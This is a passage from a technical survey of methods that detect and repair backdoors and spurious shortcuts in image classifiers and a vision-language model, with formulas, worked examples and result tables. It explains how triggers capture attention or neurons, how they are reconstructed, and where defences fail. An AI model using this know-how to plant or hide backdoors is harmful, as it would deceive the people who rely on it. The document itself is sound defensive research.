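*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a hot-fix for transformers. Each row of a transformer's attention matrix sums to one and shows how much one image patch draws on the others. Each column shows how much weight all the patches give to a single patch. In a backdoored transformer trained on handwritten digits, the entries in the trigger's columns averaged 0.71.

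Raw attention can be a poor guide to what a model used, so the researchers checked whether these columns mattered. They took 100 images on which the trigger had worked and set the trigger's columns to zero. The attack then succeeded on only 3 of the images, compared with an average of 99.3 when they zeroed the other columns one at a time.

AtPatch has to find the right columns in a new image, which takes some preparation. Engineers rarely know the trigger, so software first reconstructs one. For a suspected target class $c$, it searches for a mask $M$ (where the trigger sits) and a pattern $\Delta$ (what it looks like) that minimise

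$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(c, f(x')\big) + \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\Delta$$

The first term is small if the model assigns the altered images $x'$ to class $c$, and the second term penalizes large masks. Weng and colleagues pair each clean image with its altered copy and call the collection of pairs the debugging set. Software labels the columns of all patches under the mask as anomalous.

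A small network, the detector, learns from these pairs. It averages the maps of all attention heads in a layer and outputs the probability that each column is anomalous. Its training rewards correct labels and pushes its internal representations of normal and anomalous columns apart. The whole preparation takes under two minutes on average.

In service, the detector checks the attention maps of every image and flags each column with a probability above 0.1. If it flags nothing, the model continues with its original maps. Otherwise AtPatch replaces each flagged column $k$ with $Q_k$, the average of that column over clean images, and rescales the rest of each row $i$ so that it sums to one again:

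$$A'_{ik} = Q_{ik}, \qquad A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1-Q_{ik}}{1-A_{ik}} \quad (j \neq k)$$

Suppose a row has the weights 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09, where the first belongs to the trigger and its clean average is 0.30. The correction lowers the first weight to 0.30 and multiplies the other two by 0.70/0.29, or about 2.4, which gives 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22. Without rescaling, the row would be 0.30, 0.20 and 0.09, and the trigger would still have the largest weight, about half of the total.

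Weng and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger on three image datasets. Across the nine combinations, the average attack success rate fell from 98.83% to 0.46%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.92% to 88.85%, a relative loss of about 0.1%, compared with 23% for CARE and 17% for IDNN, which both alter the network's neurons for every input.

The detector and the rescaling are both necessary. With a faint trigger on digits, attack success was 0.9% with the full method but 89.3% with one to three randomly chosen columns. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, it was 0.6% with rescaling and 22.4% without it.

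The researchers examined the detector in the six settings where the repair worked least well. Three of these involved tabular data, such as census records, on which AtPatch corrects models whose answers change with a person's race, sex or age. The detector wrongly flagged between 2% and 10% of clean attention maps and missed at most 0.6% of anomalous ones. These rates are for single maps, and a transformer has one per layer, so the share of clean images in which AtPatch changes at least one map could be higher.

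The detector's false alarms seem to do little harm. In the CIFAR-10 test it flagged 8.2% of clean maps, yet accuracy was 81.92% with the repair and 81.74% without it. Replacing a normal column with an average normal column probably barely changes the model's output.

AtPatch is also fast. A prediction took 0.5 milliseconds without it. Checking the maps added 0.1 milliseconds if the detector flagged nothing, and detection and repair together added 0.8 milliseconds if it flagged a column.

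The main weakness of the evidence is that all the image tests used small pictures of digits, clothes or everyday objects, in ten classes. A detector trained on digits still worked on clothes, with an attack success rate of 1.13%, but if an attacker plants a new trigger, engineers have to reconstruct it and retrain the detector. Huang and colleagues' DetectViT raises an alarm without any knowledge of the trigger, but its two scores describe the whole image and do not identify which columns to replace.

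### A larger model and no example of the trigger

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses. Its method, CleanSight, needs only clean examples and protects models that answer questions about images or write captions. These models process image patches together with the words of the user's prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger draws attention away from the words and towards the image.

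For each attention head in three middle layers, CleanSight divides the attention on the image by the attention on the prompt. It then measures how far these ratios $s$ lie from their means $\mu$ on clean examples, in units of their standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$d = \Big\lVert \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} \Big\rVert_2$$

Suppose two heads have mean ratios of 0.4 and 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. For a new image with ratios of 0.9 and 1.2, the deviations are 5 and 3, and $d$ is 5.8. CleanSight flags an image if $d$ exceeds the value that only 1% of the clean examples exceed. It then finds the image patches that received unusually high attention from any head and blocks them in all later layers by adding a large negative number to their attention scores before the softmax. The softmax redistributes their weight among the remaining patches and words, so no separate rescaling step is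 needed.

The researchers planted six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested each on four datasets. In all 24 combinations, CleanSight reduced attack success from at least 92% to under 5%. They describe the quality of answers to clean inputs as almost unchanged. This is true of most combinations, but in one the score on clean questions fell from 66.5 to 53.3. If CleanSight really flagged only 1% of clean inputs, it would have lowered the score by less than one point, so either it flagged more of them in that combination or something else went wrong.

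The false-alarm rate depends on how many clean examples are available. The researchers normally used 200. With about 10, the detector still caught nearly all triggers, but its false-alarm rate could approach 20%.

### Repainting the suspect region

Doan and colleagues' Februus repairs the image itself, by cutting out the region that Grad-CAM scores highest and repainting it. The repainting network learns by filling randomly placed holes in unlabelled images, while two other networks learn to distinguish its results from real images, one using the whole image and the other only the filled patch. Engineers test on clean images to find the largest region they can cut out while lowering accuracy by less than 2%.

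There is no detector in Februus. It repairs every image, so clean images pay for the protection:

| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on repaired triggered images | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% |
| German traffic signs | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% |
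| Faces | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% |

Because triggers are rare, a loss of 1.65 percentage points in accuracy on German signs could add more errors than Februus prevents. If 10 signs in 10,000 carried a trigger, Februus would stop about 10 attacks and cause about 165 additional errors on clean signs. That could still be worthwhile if a successful attack were far more dangerous than an ordinary error.

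Oddly, on both sign datasets the model did better on repaired triggered signs than on repaired clean ones. This is probably because Grad-CAM highlights the trigger if there is one, but on a clean sign it highlights the sign itself, and Februus then cuts out and repaints part of what the model needs.

Large triggers are harder to repair because the generator must fill in more of the picture. With a trigger covering a quarter of a German traffic sign, attack success was still only 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. Februus was also less effective against a backdoor that worked only on the faces of certain people, reducing attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%. Removing more of each image would have lowered accuracy further. The repair takes 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics processor, much slower than AtPatch, although the models and hardware differ.

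### Projecting out a direction

Cutting out a region helps little when a spurious feature has no clear outline, such as a bright reflection in a skin photograph. The feature may still have a recognisable effect inside the network. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, describe two ways to use this effect, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC).

The first, A-ClArC, adds the spurious feature to training images of other classes and continues training, so that the feature no longer predicts one class. This changes the weights and takes time and training data. In a test on digits, the researchers coloured 20% of the examples of one class. When every test digit had that colour, some of the models classified only 10% of them correctly. After A-ClArC, all the models came close to their normal accuracy of about 99%. Results on ImageNet were mixed. For example,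 the method made a network much less sensitive to a jigsaw pattern but hardly changed its response to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks.

P-ClArC needs no further training. Engineers collect images with and without the spurious feature and record the activations in one layer. From these, software estimates a direction $v$ of length one that leads from the activations without the feature to those with it. During inference, it replaces the activations $a$ of each image with

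$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the feature. The product $v^{\top}(a-z)$ measures how far the image lies from that average along $v$, and the formula subtracts exactly this distance. If images without a reflection average 1 along the reflection direction and a new image measures 5, the projection moves it back by 4 and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. Anders and colleagues call this suppression and not unlearning, because the network has no chance to adapt.

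The projection is harmless to clean images only if they barely vary along $v$, which requires the network to represent everything except the reflection in directions perpendicular to $v$. If an image without a reflection has a value of 4 along $v$ because it shows pale skin, the projection moves it back by 3 and removes valid evidence.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (*Reactive Model Correction*, 2024) found that such overlaps are common. They trained networks on computer-generated images of ten classes of birds and added ten background objects that appeared only with the first class. In one network, the direction of one object and the average direction of a bird class had a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical directions). In photographs of skin lesions, pale skin and white patches strongly activated the reflection direction.

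Anders and colleagues also show that, for a simple linear classifier, engineers can build the projection into the weights because its formula is the same for every image. Applying the projection during inference therefore has an advantage only if software can do so for some images and not others.

### Applying the projection only when needed

Bareeva and colleagues' reactive correction, R-ClArC, suppresses a spurious feature only when a condition is met. Their motivating example is a network that relies on hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing "hurdle" may also suppress "stripes", which the network needs to recognise a zebra. With R-ClArC, the model first processes the image normally. If the condition is met, software repeats the last part of the computation with a projection that suppresses the feature. The researchers tested two conditions, separately and together: that the model predicts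 a class associated with the spurious feature, and that a linear classifier detects the feature in the model's activations.

The table gives the accuracy on images without any of the spurious features. The skin lesion networks had learned to rely on reflections, band-aids and marks from a skin marker.

| Images and network | No correction | Always corrected | Corrected only if both conditions hold |
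|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| Skin lesions, VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| Birds, VGG-16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% |

Correcting all ten background objects unconditionally made two of the bird networks clearly worse than guessing, and applying the conditions prevented nearly all of this damage.

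CleanSight shows a similar difference between correcting every image and correcting only those in which a trigger is detected. With a patch trigger, the model's score on clean questions was 62.9 without any defence and 62.6 with CleanSight. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detector and blocked patches in every image, attack success was still zero but the clean score fell to 52.5. For two other triggers, removing the detector lowered the clean score by 9 to 14 points. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) also argues for detecting triggers first, in robots controlled by vision-language models. It criticises an earlier defence for masking random parts of the image without detecting a trigger, which often damages the content, and proposes locating the patches with abnormal attention before reconstructing the image.

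Correcting only the images that meet a condition protects clean images, but it doesn't help if the correction itself is ineffective. In another experiment, Bareeva and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two kinds of bird, with a green box as a backdoor trigger. On images with the box, conditional correction raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 12.1% to 97.0%, but VGG-16 stayed at 27.3% and EfficientNet at 6.1%. For these two networks, correcting every image gave even worse results. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so engineers who looked only at that measure might think all three repairs had succeeded.

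A correction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the test with ten background objects, EfficientNet recognised 97.0% of the birds that appeared with these objects before conditional correction, and 1.5% after it. Either the model had relied almost entirely on the objects, or the projection had also removed features of the bird. The overlap between directions makes the second explanation plausible.

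### When the detector is wrong

If the detector misses an abnormal decision, the repair does nothing. Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every skin image in one test set, which lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 20.1%. Correcting every image raised it to 56.8%. Correcting just the images in which the linear classifier found a reflection raised it only to 27.6%, which the researchers attribute to missed reflections.

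Yet the same classifier had been right on 93.4% of held-out images. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there were up to five images without a reflection for each image with one. At a ratio of five to one, a classifier that always output "no reflection" would be right 83% of the time. The added reflections may also have differed from the natural ones in the classifier's training data. Engineers should therefore measure the detector's recall separately before relying on a conditional repair.

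A false alarm applies the repair to a decision that did not need it. When a monitor only sends images to a person, a false alarm costs that person's time, but an automatic repair can replace a correct answer with a wrong one unnoticed. How much this matters depends on the detector and also on how much damage the repair does. Let $\pi$ be the share of images on which the defect causes a wrong answer, $m$ the detector's miss rate and $f$ its false positive rate. Let $r$ be the share of detected wrong answers that the repair corrects, and $h$ the share of normal decisions that it spoils when applied to them. If all normal decisions are correct, the share of correct decisions changes by

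$$\pi\,(1-m)\,r \;-\; (1-\pi)\,f\,h$$

Repairing every image is the special case with $m = 0$ and $f = 1$. Suppose the defect affects 100 of 10,000 images, the repair corrects 80% of the wrong answers it is applied to, and the detector misses 10% of them and has a false positive rate of 5%:

| Normal decisions spoiled when repaired | Images repaired | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
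|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | 80 | 2,970 |
| 30% | Flagged | 72 | 149 |
| 2% | All | 80 | 198 |
| 2% | Flagged | 72 | 10 |

The harsh repair does more harm than good even when applied selectively. Only the mild repair with a detector improves the model overall. P-ClArC resembles the harsh repair, since applying it to all clean skin images lowered EfficientNet's accuracy on them by 34 points. AtPatch seems closer to the mild repair, because accuracy hardly changed despite the false alarms.

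The calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that the repair harms falsely flagged images no more than other clean images. In Bareeva and colleagues' experiments, the detector and the projection used activations from the same layer, so a clean image with a patch of pale skin that resembles a reflection is both more likely to trigger a false alarm and likely to lose more evidence in the projection.

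The detector can also flag the right image but the wrong part of it, and these repairs need both to be right. When Zhang and colleagues kept CleanSight's detector but blocked 90% of the image patches at random, the attacks still succeeded almost every time. AtPatch likewise failed with randomly chosen columns.

Attributions could provide a more precise condition for correction. Bareeva and colleagues suggest correcting a decision only if attributions show that the spurious feature contributed to it, or if the prototypes of Dreyer and colleagues assign the decision to a pattern that experts have rejected. This would leave decisions unchanged when the feature is present but the model did not use it. Bareeva and colleagues did not test either condition, and an unfaithful attribution map would cause the repair to miss some faulty decisions and alter some sound ones.

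## Correcting the defect by editing weights

A hot-fix leaves the defect in the model, so it has to run for as long as the model does, and it fails whenever its detector misses an image. A weight edit changes the model itself, so the corrected model needs no detector and takes no longer per image than the original. But the edit applies to every image, so a mistake in it can spoil decisions that no monitor would have flagged.

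Once engineers confirm that an alarm points to a lasting defect, they can use examples of faulty and normal behaviour to look for the part of the network that produces the fault, a step called fault localization. Even ResNet-18, a small network, has about 11 million weights, and changing many of them based on a few images could damage much of what the network has learned.

### Finding the neurons responsible

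Localization is useful only if a small part of the network causes most of the fault. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in *Model Doctor*. They measured how strongly each class score responded to each convolution kernel, the small filter that produces one feature map, and found that each class depended mainly on a few kernels in the last few layers. They then trained 16 classifiers further while penalizing the influence of the other kernels, which raised accuracy by 1 to 5%. This still requires a training run, and later methods try to change much less.

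CARE, the method of Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, tests neurons by intervening on them. Software holds a neuron $x$ at a fixed value $\beta$, lets the rest of the network compute as usual on many sample inputs, and averages a measure $y$ of the fault:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \mid do(x=\beta)\big]$$

For a backdoor, $y$ is the output for the attacker's class. Suppose this output averages 0.10 when one neuron is fixed at 2, and 0.80 when another is fixed at 2. The second neuron is the better candidate for repair. CARE ranks all the neurons it examines and keeps the top 10%.

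It then searches for better weights for these neurons by particle swarm optimization. Twenty candidate repairs start from the original weights. In each round, every candidate continues partly in its previous direction, and also moves towards the best weights it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. The search minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{fault rate} + \alpha\,(1-\text{accuracy})$$

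The researchers used $\alpha = 0.2$ for backdoors. A candidate with 10% attack success and 90% accuracy then scores 0.10, while one with no attack success and 80% accuracy scores 0.04. The search minimizes this score, so it picks the second. As a safeguard, CARE rejects the final repair if accuracy has dropped by more than 3%.

On three small networks that classified traffic signs, digits and clothes, CARE reduced the attack success rate from over 98% to under 1% in eight to nine minutes on a two-core processor. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on two networks and rose slightly on the third. Software reconstructed the trigger before the repair, so engineers did not need to know it in advance.

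The choice of neurons mattered a lot. With CARE's neurons, the search removed 99.5% of the attack success on average. With the same number of neurons chosen by their gradients, it removed 27%, and with randomly chosen neurons, 6%. Searching over all the weights for the same length of time removed 36%.

CARE has done worse on other networks, including those in the AtPatch comparison. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team, tried it on VGG16 with larger photographs in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. It reduced attack success by less than 2% and took 11 hours, mostly for localization, which is slow in networks with many neurons because CARE tests them one at a time.

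IDNN (ISSTA 2024) repairs a model by "freezing" neurons instead of searching over weights. A frozen neuron gives the same output for every image. IDNN looks for the smallest set of neurons that would remove the fault if frozen. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.2 on clean images and 5 when a trigger is present, and its weight towards the attacker's class is 2. The trigger raises that class's logit by 9.6 through this neuron. Freezing the neuron at 0.2 removes this rise. Engineers can freeze a neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero and adjusting its bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs.

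Freezing also discards anything useful the neuron contributed to decisions on clean inputs, which may be why IDNN lost so much clean accuracy in the AtPatch comparison. On census and credit records in the 2026 comparison, IDNN reduced a measure of unfairness between groups by 68% on average and accuracy by 4%.

### Localization with and without an answer key

SHARPEN, the 2026 team's own method, uses Shapley-based attributions. It runs the same triggered image through the faulty model and a clean model, and uses DeepSHAP to compute how much each unit in a layer contributed to the output. A layer's score is the average difference between the two models:

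$$C_L(l) = \frac{1}{M_l}\sum_{k=1}^{M_l}\big|S^{(l)}_{\text{faulty}}(k) - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}(k)\big|$$

Here $M_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. If two units contribute 0.2 and 0.1 in the clean model and 0.9 and 0.2 in the faulty one, the layer scores 0.4. SHARPEN picks the layers with the highest scores, then the units in those layers whose contributions differ most between the two models.

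To repair these units, the method draws random changes to their weights from a normal distribution, keeps the best ones and reshapes the distribution around them. The distribution's covariance records which weights should change together. The search penalizes the remaining fault, lost accuracy, unusual activations and large weight changes.

On VGG13, SHARPEN reduced attack success by an average of 98.7% across three kinds of trigger, and it reduced accuracy by about 1%. Changing randomly chosen neurons instead reduced attack success by only 0.5%. On VGG16, SHARPEN almost eliminated the effect of the simplest trigger, a small patch, but accuracy fell by 11.3%. Repairs took 80 seconds on average.

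However, the clean model in this procedure is the same network before the attack. Engineers who still have that version could redeploy it, unless the later training also taught the model something they need. The comparison with random neurons therefore shows how well repair works when engineers can locate the defect by comparing the model with its clean version. It provides little evidence about finding a fault in a model that they received with the backdoor already inside.

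In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested localization under harder conditions. They planted backdoors in chosen neurons, mostly by training only those neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned images. They kept 1,654 models in which switching off the chosen neurons reduced attack success by more than 50 points. They then ran six localization methods, four from backdoor defence and two from software engineering, to find the neurons using the faulty model and a few clean images.

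The score adds up the correctly identified neurons' shares of the backdoor's effect, then lowers the total for each neuron wrongly identified as faulty. For example, if 10 neurons are faulty and a method names 10 but gets only four right, and those four produce 60% of the effect, the score is 0.6 × 10/16, or 37.5%. The six methods averaged 17.64%. Removing the suspected neurons reduced attack success by 40 points on average, and retraining them reduced it by 41, so both repairs usually left much of the backdoor intact.

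The final layer was also trained on the poisoned images, and switching off the labelled neurons did not always stop the attack completely. Some neurons counted as false positives may therefore have contributed to the fault. Even so, the modest effect of the repairs suggests that the methods missed important parts of the fault.

### Comparing whole inference graphs

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns across many neurons at once. For each input, it records a graph of the active neurons and the connections between them. It then trains a second network to distinguish the graphs of normal inputs from those of inputs altered by an attack, which the network did with 99% accuracy. An attribution method then identifies the neurons and connections that the second network relied on.

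DeepProv turns these findings into candidate repairs. If a neuron is active only during attacks, DeepProv sets its activation to zero. It moves the activations of other suspicious neurons part of the way towards their typical values on normal inputs. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 and its typical value is 1, moving it halfway gives 3. These repairs are hot-fixes because they change activations, not weights, but the graphs could also help engineers decide which weights to edit.

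DeepProv scores each candidate repair by adding the change in normal accuracy to the average change in accuracy under attack. If a repair lowers normal accuracy by 1 point and raises accuracy under two attacks by 6 and 2 points, it scores −1 + 4 = 3, so DeepProv keeps it. Across image and malware classifiers, repairing one layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average.

The score gives normal and attacked inputs equal weight, which may be wrong for a model in use. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the repair above would lower overall accuracy by almost one percentage point. Engineers could weight the repair's effects on normal and attacked inputs by how often they expect attacks and how much harm each kind of error would do.

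### A layer as an associative memory

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use attributions to choose a layer and then calculate a small edit to it. They need a corrupted image, such as one with a trigger, and a cleaned copy of it. The edit is meant to make the layer respond to the corrupted image as it already does to the clean one.

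They treat the layer as an associative memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The features entering the layer at one position form a key $k$, a list of numbers. The layer multiplies the key by its weights $W$ and gives the value $v = Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the key from the corrupted image and $v^*$ the value from the cleaned one. The edited weights have the form

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

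where the columns of $K$ are keys the layer already knows. Software looks for the vector $\Lambda$ that brings the layer's output for $k^*$ as close as possible to $v^*$. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Any other key $k$ shifts by

$$W'k - Wk = \Lambda\,\big(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k\big)$$

In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k^* = (1, 0)$. If the layer currently outputs (4, 0) for this key and should output (1, 1), then $\Lambda = (-3, 1)$. The edit doesn't change the output for a clean feature with the key (0, 1), because that key is orthogonal to $k^*$. But it shifts the output for a clean feature with the key (0.6, 0.8) by $0.6\Lambda$, or (−1.8, 0.6). The same kind of overlap made P-ClArC remove evidence of pale skin along with reflections.

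The matrix $C$ reduces the damage to common features. Suppose $k^* = (1, 1)$, so that the trigger shares the second direction with many clean images. If $C$ were the identity, the edit would shift the output for the key $(0, 1)$ half as much as the output for $k^*$. If $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal because known keys are larger in the second direction, the output for $(0, 1)$ shifts only a fifth as much. The edit relies more on the first direction, where it affects known keys less.

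Earlier researchers used rank-one edits to teach models something new, for example that a car can have wooden wheels. Yang and colleagues argue that correcting a known fault is easier, because the model already produces the right value for the clean image and, if it was trained on both clean and corrupted images, $C$ can include the corrupted key. If the training data never contained anything like $k^*$, part of the key may lie in a direction that $C$ doesn't cover, so the edit can't properly separate it from other keys.

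They present this as a way to preserve what the model has learned, but it ensures only that $C$ describes the corrupted key. Clean keys can still shift, as (0.6, 0.8) does in the simplest case above, even though $C$ describes every direction there.

### Choosing the layer and repeating the edit

Earlier work usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of ResNet-18 separately and found that the best layer to edit depended on the dataset and the fault. They therefore estimate in advance which layer would respond most.

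The estimate uses Integrated Gradients with the corrupted image $\tilde{x}$ in place of a black baseline and the cleaned image $x$ as the endpoint. For feature $i$ of layer $l$, whose value is $f_{l,i}$, the attribution is

$$M_i^l = \big(f_{l,i}(x) - f_{l,i}(\tilde{x})\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat{x})}{\partial f_{l,i}(\hat{x})}\,d\alpha, \qquad \hat{x} = \tilde{x} + \alpha(x-\tilde{x})$$

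where $f$ is the model's output. Because the path runs between two versions of one picture, the attributions concern only what changed between them. The layer's score combines them with the direction of the edit:

$$\hat G_l = \big\lVert M^l\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}\big\rVert_F$$

A layer's score equals the length of its attribution vector $M^l$ multiplied by the length of its edit direction $C^{-1}k^*$. A layer with attributions (0.3, 0.4) and an edit direction of length 2 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1. A layer with attributions (0.6, 0.1) and an edit direction of length 1 scores about 0.61, so the software edits the first of the two.

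Yang and colleagues compare layers on the grounds that every layer's attributions sum to the same change in output. With this formula, that is exactly true only if the layer's features change linearly as the picture changes. Suppose a layer squares its input and the next layer squares the result. Moving the input from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but the formula attributes only 2/3 to the first layer's feature. Yang and colleagues also approximate the integral with two steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. The score is therefore a rough guide, to be judged by how well it works in practice.

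In a small test, the highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in four of five ResNet-18 models, four of five ResNet-34 models and one of two EfficientNet-B4 models. The best layer was always among the five highest-scoring.

One edit may leave part of the fault in place, and it changes the network, so another layer may respond best next. The method therefore works in a loop:

1. Compute the score for every layer and choose the highest.
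2. Edit that layer for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Measure the accuracy lost on ordinary images and the remaining gap between the outputs for the corrupted and cleaned versions.
4. Keep the edit if the accuracy loss is within the budget, and start again if the gap is still too large. If the loss exceeds the budget, return the previous version.

The budget was 3% of accuracy for backdoors, 7% for most spurious features and 5% for skin lesions.

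### What one cleaned image can do

The main backdoor test used ResNet-18, with a half-transparent browser logo as the trigger. The table compares the loop with editing only the last layer, fine-tuning (further training) the last convolutional layer, and the two ClArC methods.

| Method and number of cleaned images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
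|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| P-ClArC, 20 | 89.97% | 6.21% | 65.42% | 8.09% |
| A-ClArC, 20 | 92.53% | 6.32% | 67.17% | 8.73% |
| Edit to last layer, 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Attribution-guided loop, 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
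| Attribution-guided loop, 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

With a single cleaned image, the loop reduced attack success to under 2% on both datasets, much further than fine-tuning did with 20 images. Most of this improvement came from the rank-one edit. With one image, editing only the last layer reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 2.57%, and choosing layers by attribution reduced it to 1.34%. On ImageNet, the loop lowered accuracy by 1.1 points more than editing only the last layer did.

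The lost accuracy matters if triggers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 ImageNet pictures contain the trigger. The one-image repair would stop about 9 attacks but add about 228 errors on clean pictures. A repair with 20 cleaned images would add about 21 errors. On CIFAR-10, the one-image repair would stop about 10 attacks and add about 2 errors. Collecting a few more cleaned images may therefore be worth the delay, especially for a model with many classes.

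The edit also worked when the trigger appeared in positions not used for the repair. Yang and colleagues trained a model to respond to the logo in five positions, then repaired it using one image with the logo at the bottom right. In that position, attack success fell from 99.74% to 6.36%. In three other positions, it fell to between 8.95% and 9.47%. The original training had included all these positions, so the test doesn't show that the edit would stop an unrelated trigger.

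For a spurious feature, a repair succeeds if it narrows the accuracy gap between images with and without the feature. The researchers added a logo to half of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class. The model then recognised that class in 100% of images with the logo and 94.42% without it. After a repair with one cleaned image, the figures were 96.15% and 94.29%, so the gap shrank from 5.58 to 1.86 points. Fine-tuning with 20 images instead widened the gap to 10.65 points.

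The skin-lesion test was more realistic because the spurious feature was in the original photographs. Many pictures of benign lesions showed coloured patches, and an EfficientNet-B4 model had learned to use the patches to classify lesions as benign. The researchers manually covered the patches in 10 pictures with skin from elsewhere in the same image.

| Method and number of cleaned images | Overall accuracy | Benign lesions without patches | Benign lesions with patches | Gap |
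|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 points |
| Fine-tuning, 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 points |
| A-ClArC, 20 | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 points |
| Edit to last layer, 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 points |
| Attribution-guided loop, 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 points |

The repair made the model rely much less on the patches, but it did not help it recognise benign lesions. It closed the gap by making the model worse on pictures with patches. At least a quarter of these pictures went from a right answer to a wrong one, which counts as a regression if only the outputs are compared. That may be acceptable if the old answers depended on the patch. The shortcut would be dangerous if it made the model call a malignant lesion benign, but we cannot measure how often the repair prevents this because both groups contain only benign lesions.

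The repair helped more clearly on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. With 10 cleaned images, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 69.2% and hardly changed overall accuracy.

### What engineers must already know

The method needs a cleaned copy of the image. In the logo tests, the researchers had added the logo themselves and still had the original. In deployment, someone has to paint over the suspected feature. The edit treats the model's response to the cleaned copy as correct, so any mistake in the cleaning goes into the weights. If cleaning an image of a stop sign also blurs part of the lettering, the edit may teach the model to respond to intact lettering as if it were blurred. In Lee's experiments, different ways of filling a block gave very different measurements,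 which suggests that the choice of replacement matters.

The argument about $C$ also requires the model to have learned from both clean and corrupted images. That is true of backdoors and of shortcuts in the training data. It may not be true of a new kind of glare from a replacement camera, even if the glare causes the same wrong answer every time. Engineers could compute $C$ from new images that include the glare, but the model would not have learned how to process them.

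The hardest requirement is that someone must already know what is spurious. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting abnormal images is usually a separate task, and they leave automatic diagnosis and cleaning to future work. They point out that engineers need only a rough idea of the affected region. But people often lacked even that in the studies by Adebayo and colleagues, where attribution maps did not help them recognise shortcuts they had not been told about.

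Besides a single cleaned image, the method also needs many images to compute $C$ and labelled images to check the accuracy budget. With all this data, engineers could try editing each of the eight layers in a ResNet-18 and keep the best result, without using attributions. Attribution would save more time in a network with hundreds of layers, but the researchers tested at most 16.

### How close these methods are to running online

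The methods differ in what they need before they can start.

| Method | What engineers must supply | What changes | Work before the repair takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Test images and a reconstructed trigger | Weights of up to 10% of the neurons examined | 8 to 9 minutes for small networks, 11 hours for VGG16 |
| IDNN | A known undesired behaviour | Outputs of a few frozen neurons | Search for the smallest set of neurons |
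| SHARPEN | The model before the attack, with triggered and clean images | Weights of selected neurons | 80 seconds on average |
| DeepProv | Normal and attacked inputs | Activations | Training a graph network and testing candidate repairs |
| Attribution-guided rectification | A corrupted image, its cleaned copy and labelled test images | One layer's weights at a time | Repeated rounds of scoring, editing and testing |

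SHARPEN takes 80 seconds, which is too slow to correct the decision that raised the alarm but fast enough to repair a copy of the model the same day. DeepProv's repairs could act during inference once the preparation is complete. For attribution-guided rectification, the slowest steps are probably confirming the defect and cleaning an image, which someone has to do before the edit.

Software could repaint the region that a monitor flagged, as Februus does, and use the result as the cleaned copy for editing the model. But if triggers are rare, most alarms may be false. After a false alarm, the software might repaint a legitimate feature and then edit the model to ignore it. Repainting alone could spoil one decision, but the edit could affect every later picture with that feature.

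A safer system would wait until several alarms pointed to the same pattern, then paste that pattern onto unrelated images, as MISA and SentiNet do. If the pattern changed how the model classified them, software could prepare a weight edit for a person to review. This would work best for triggers that an attacker uses repeatedly. A shortcut that usually leads to right answers, such as the source tags on the horse pictures, might never cause enough alarms to start the process.

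## Side effects and guarantees of a repair

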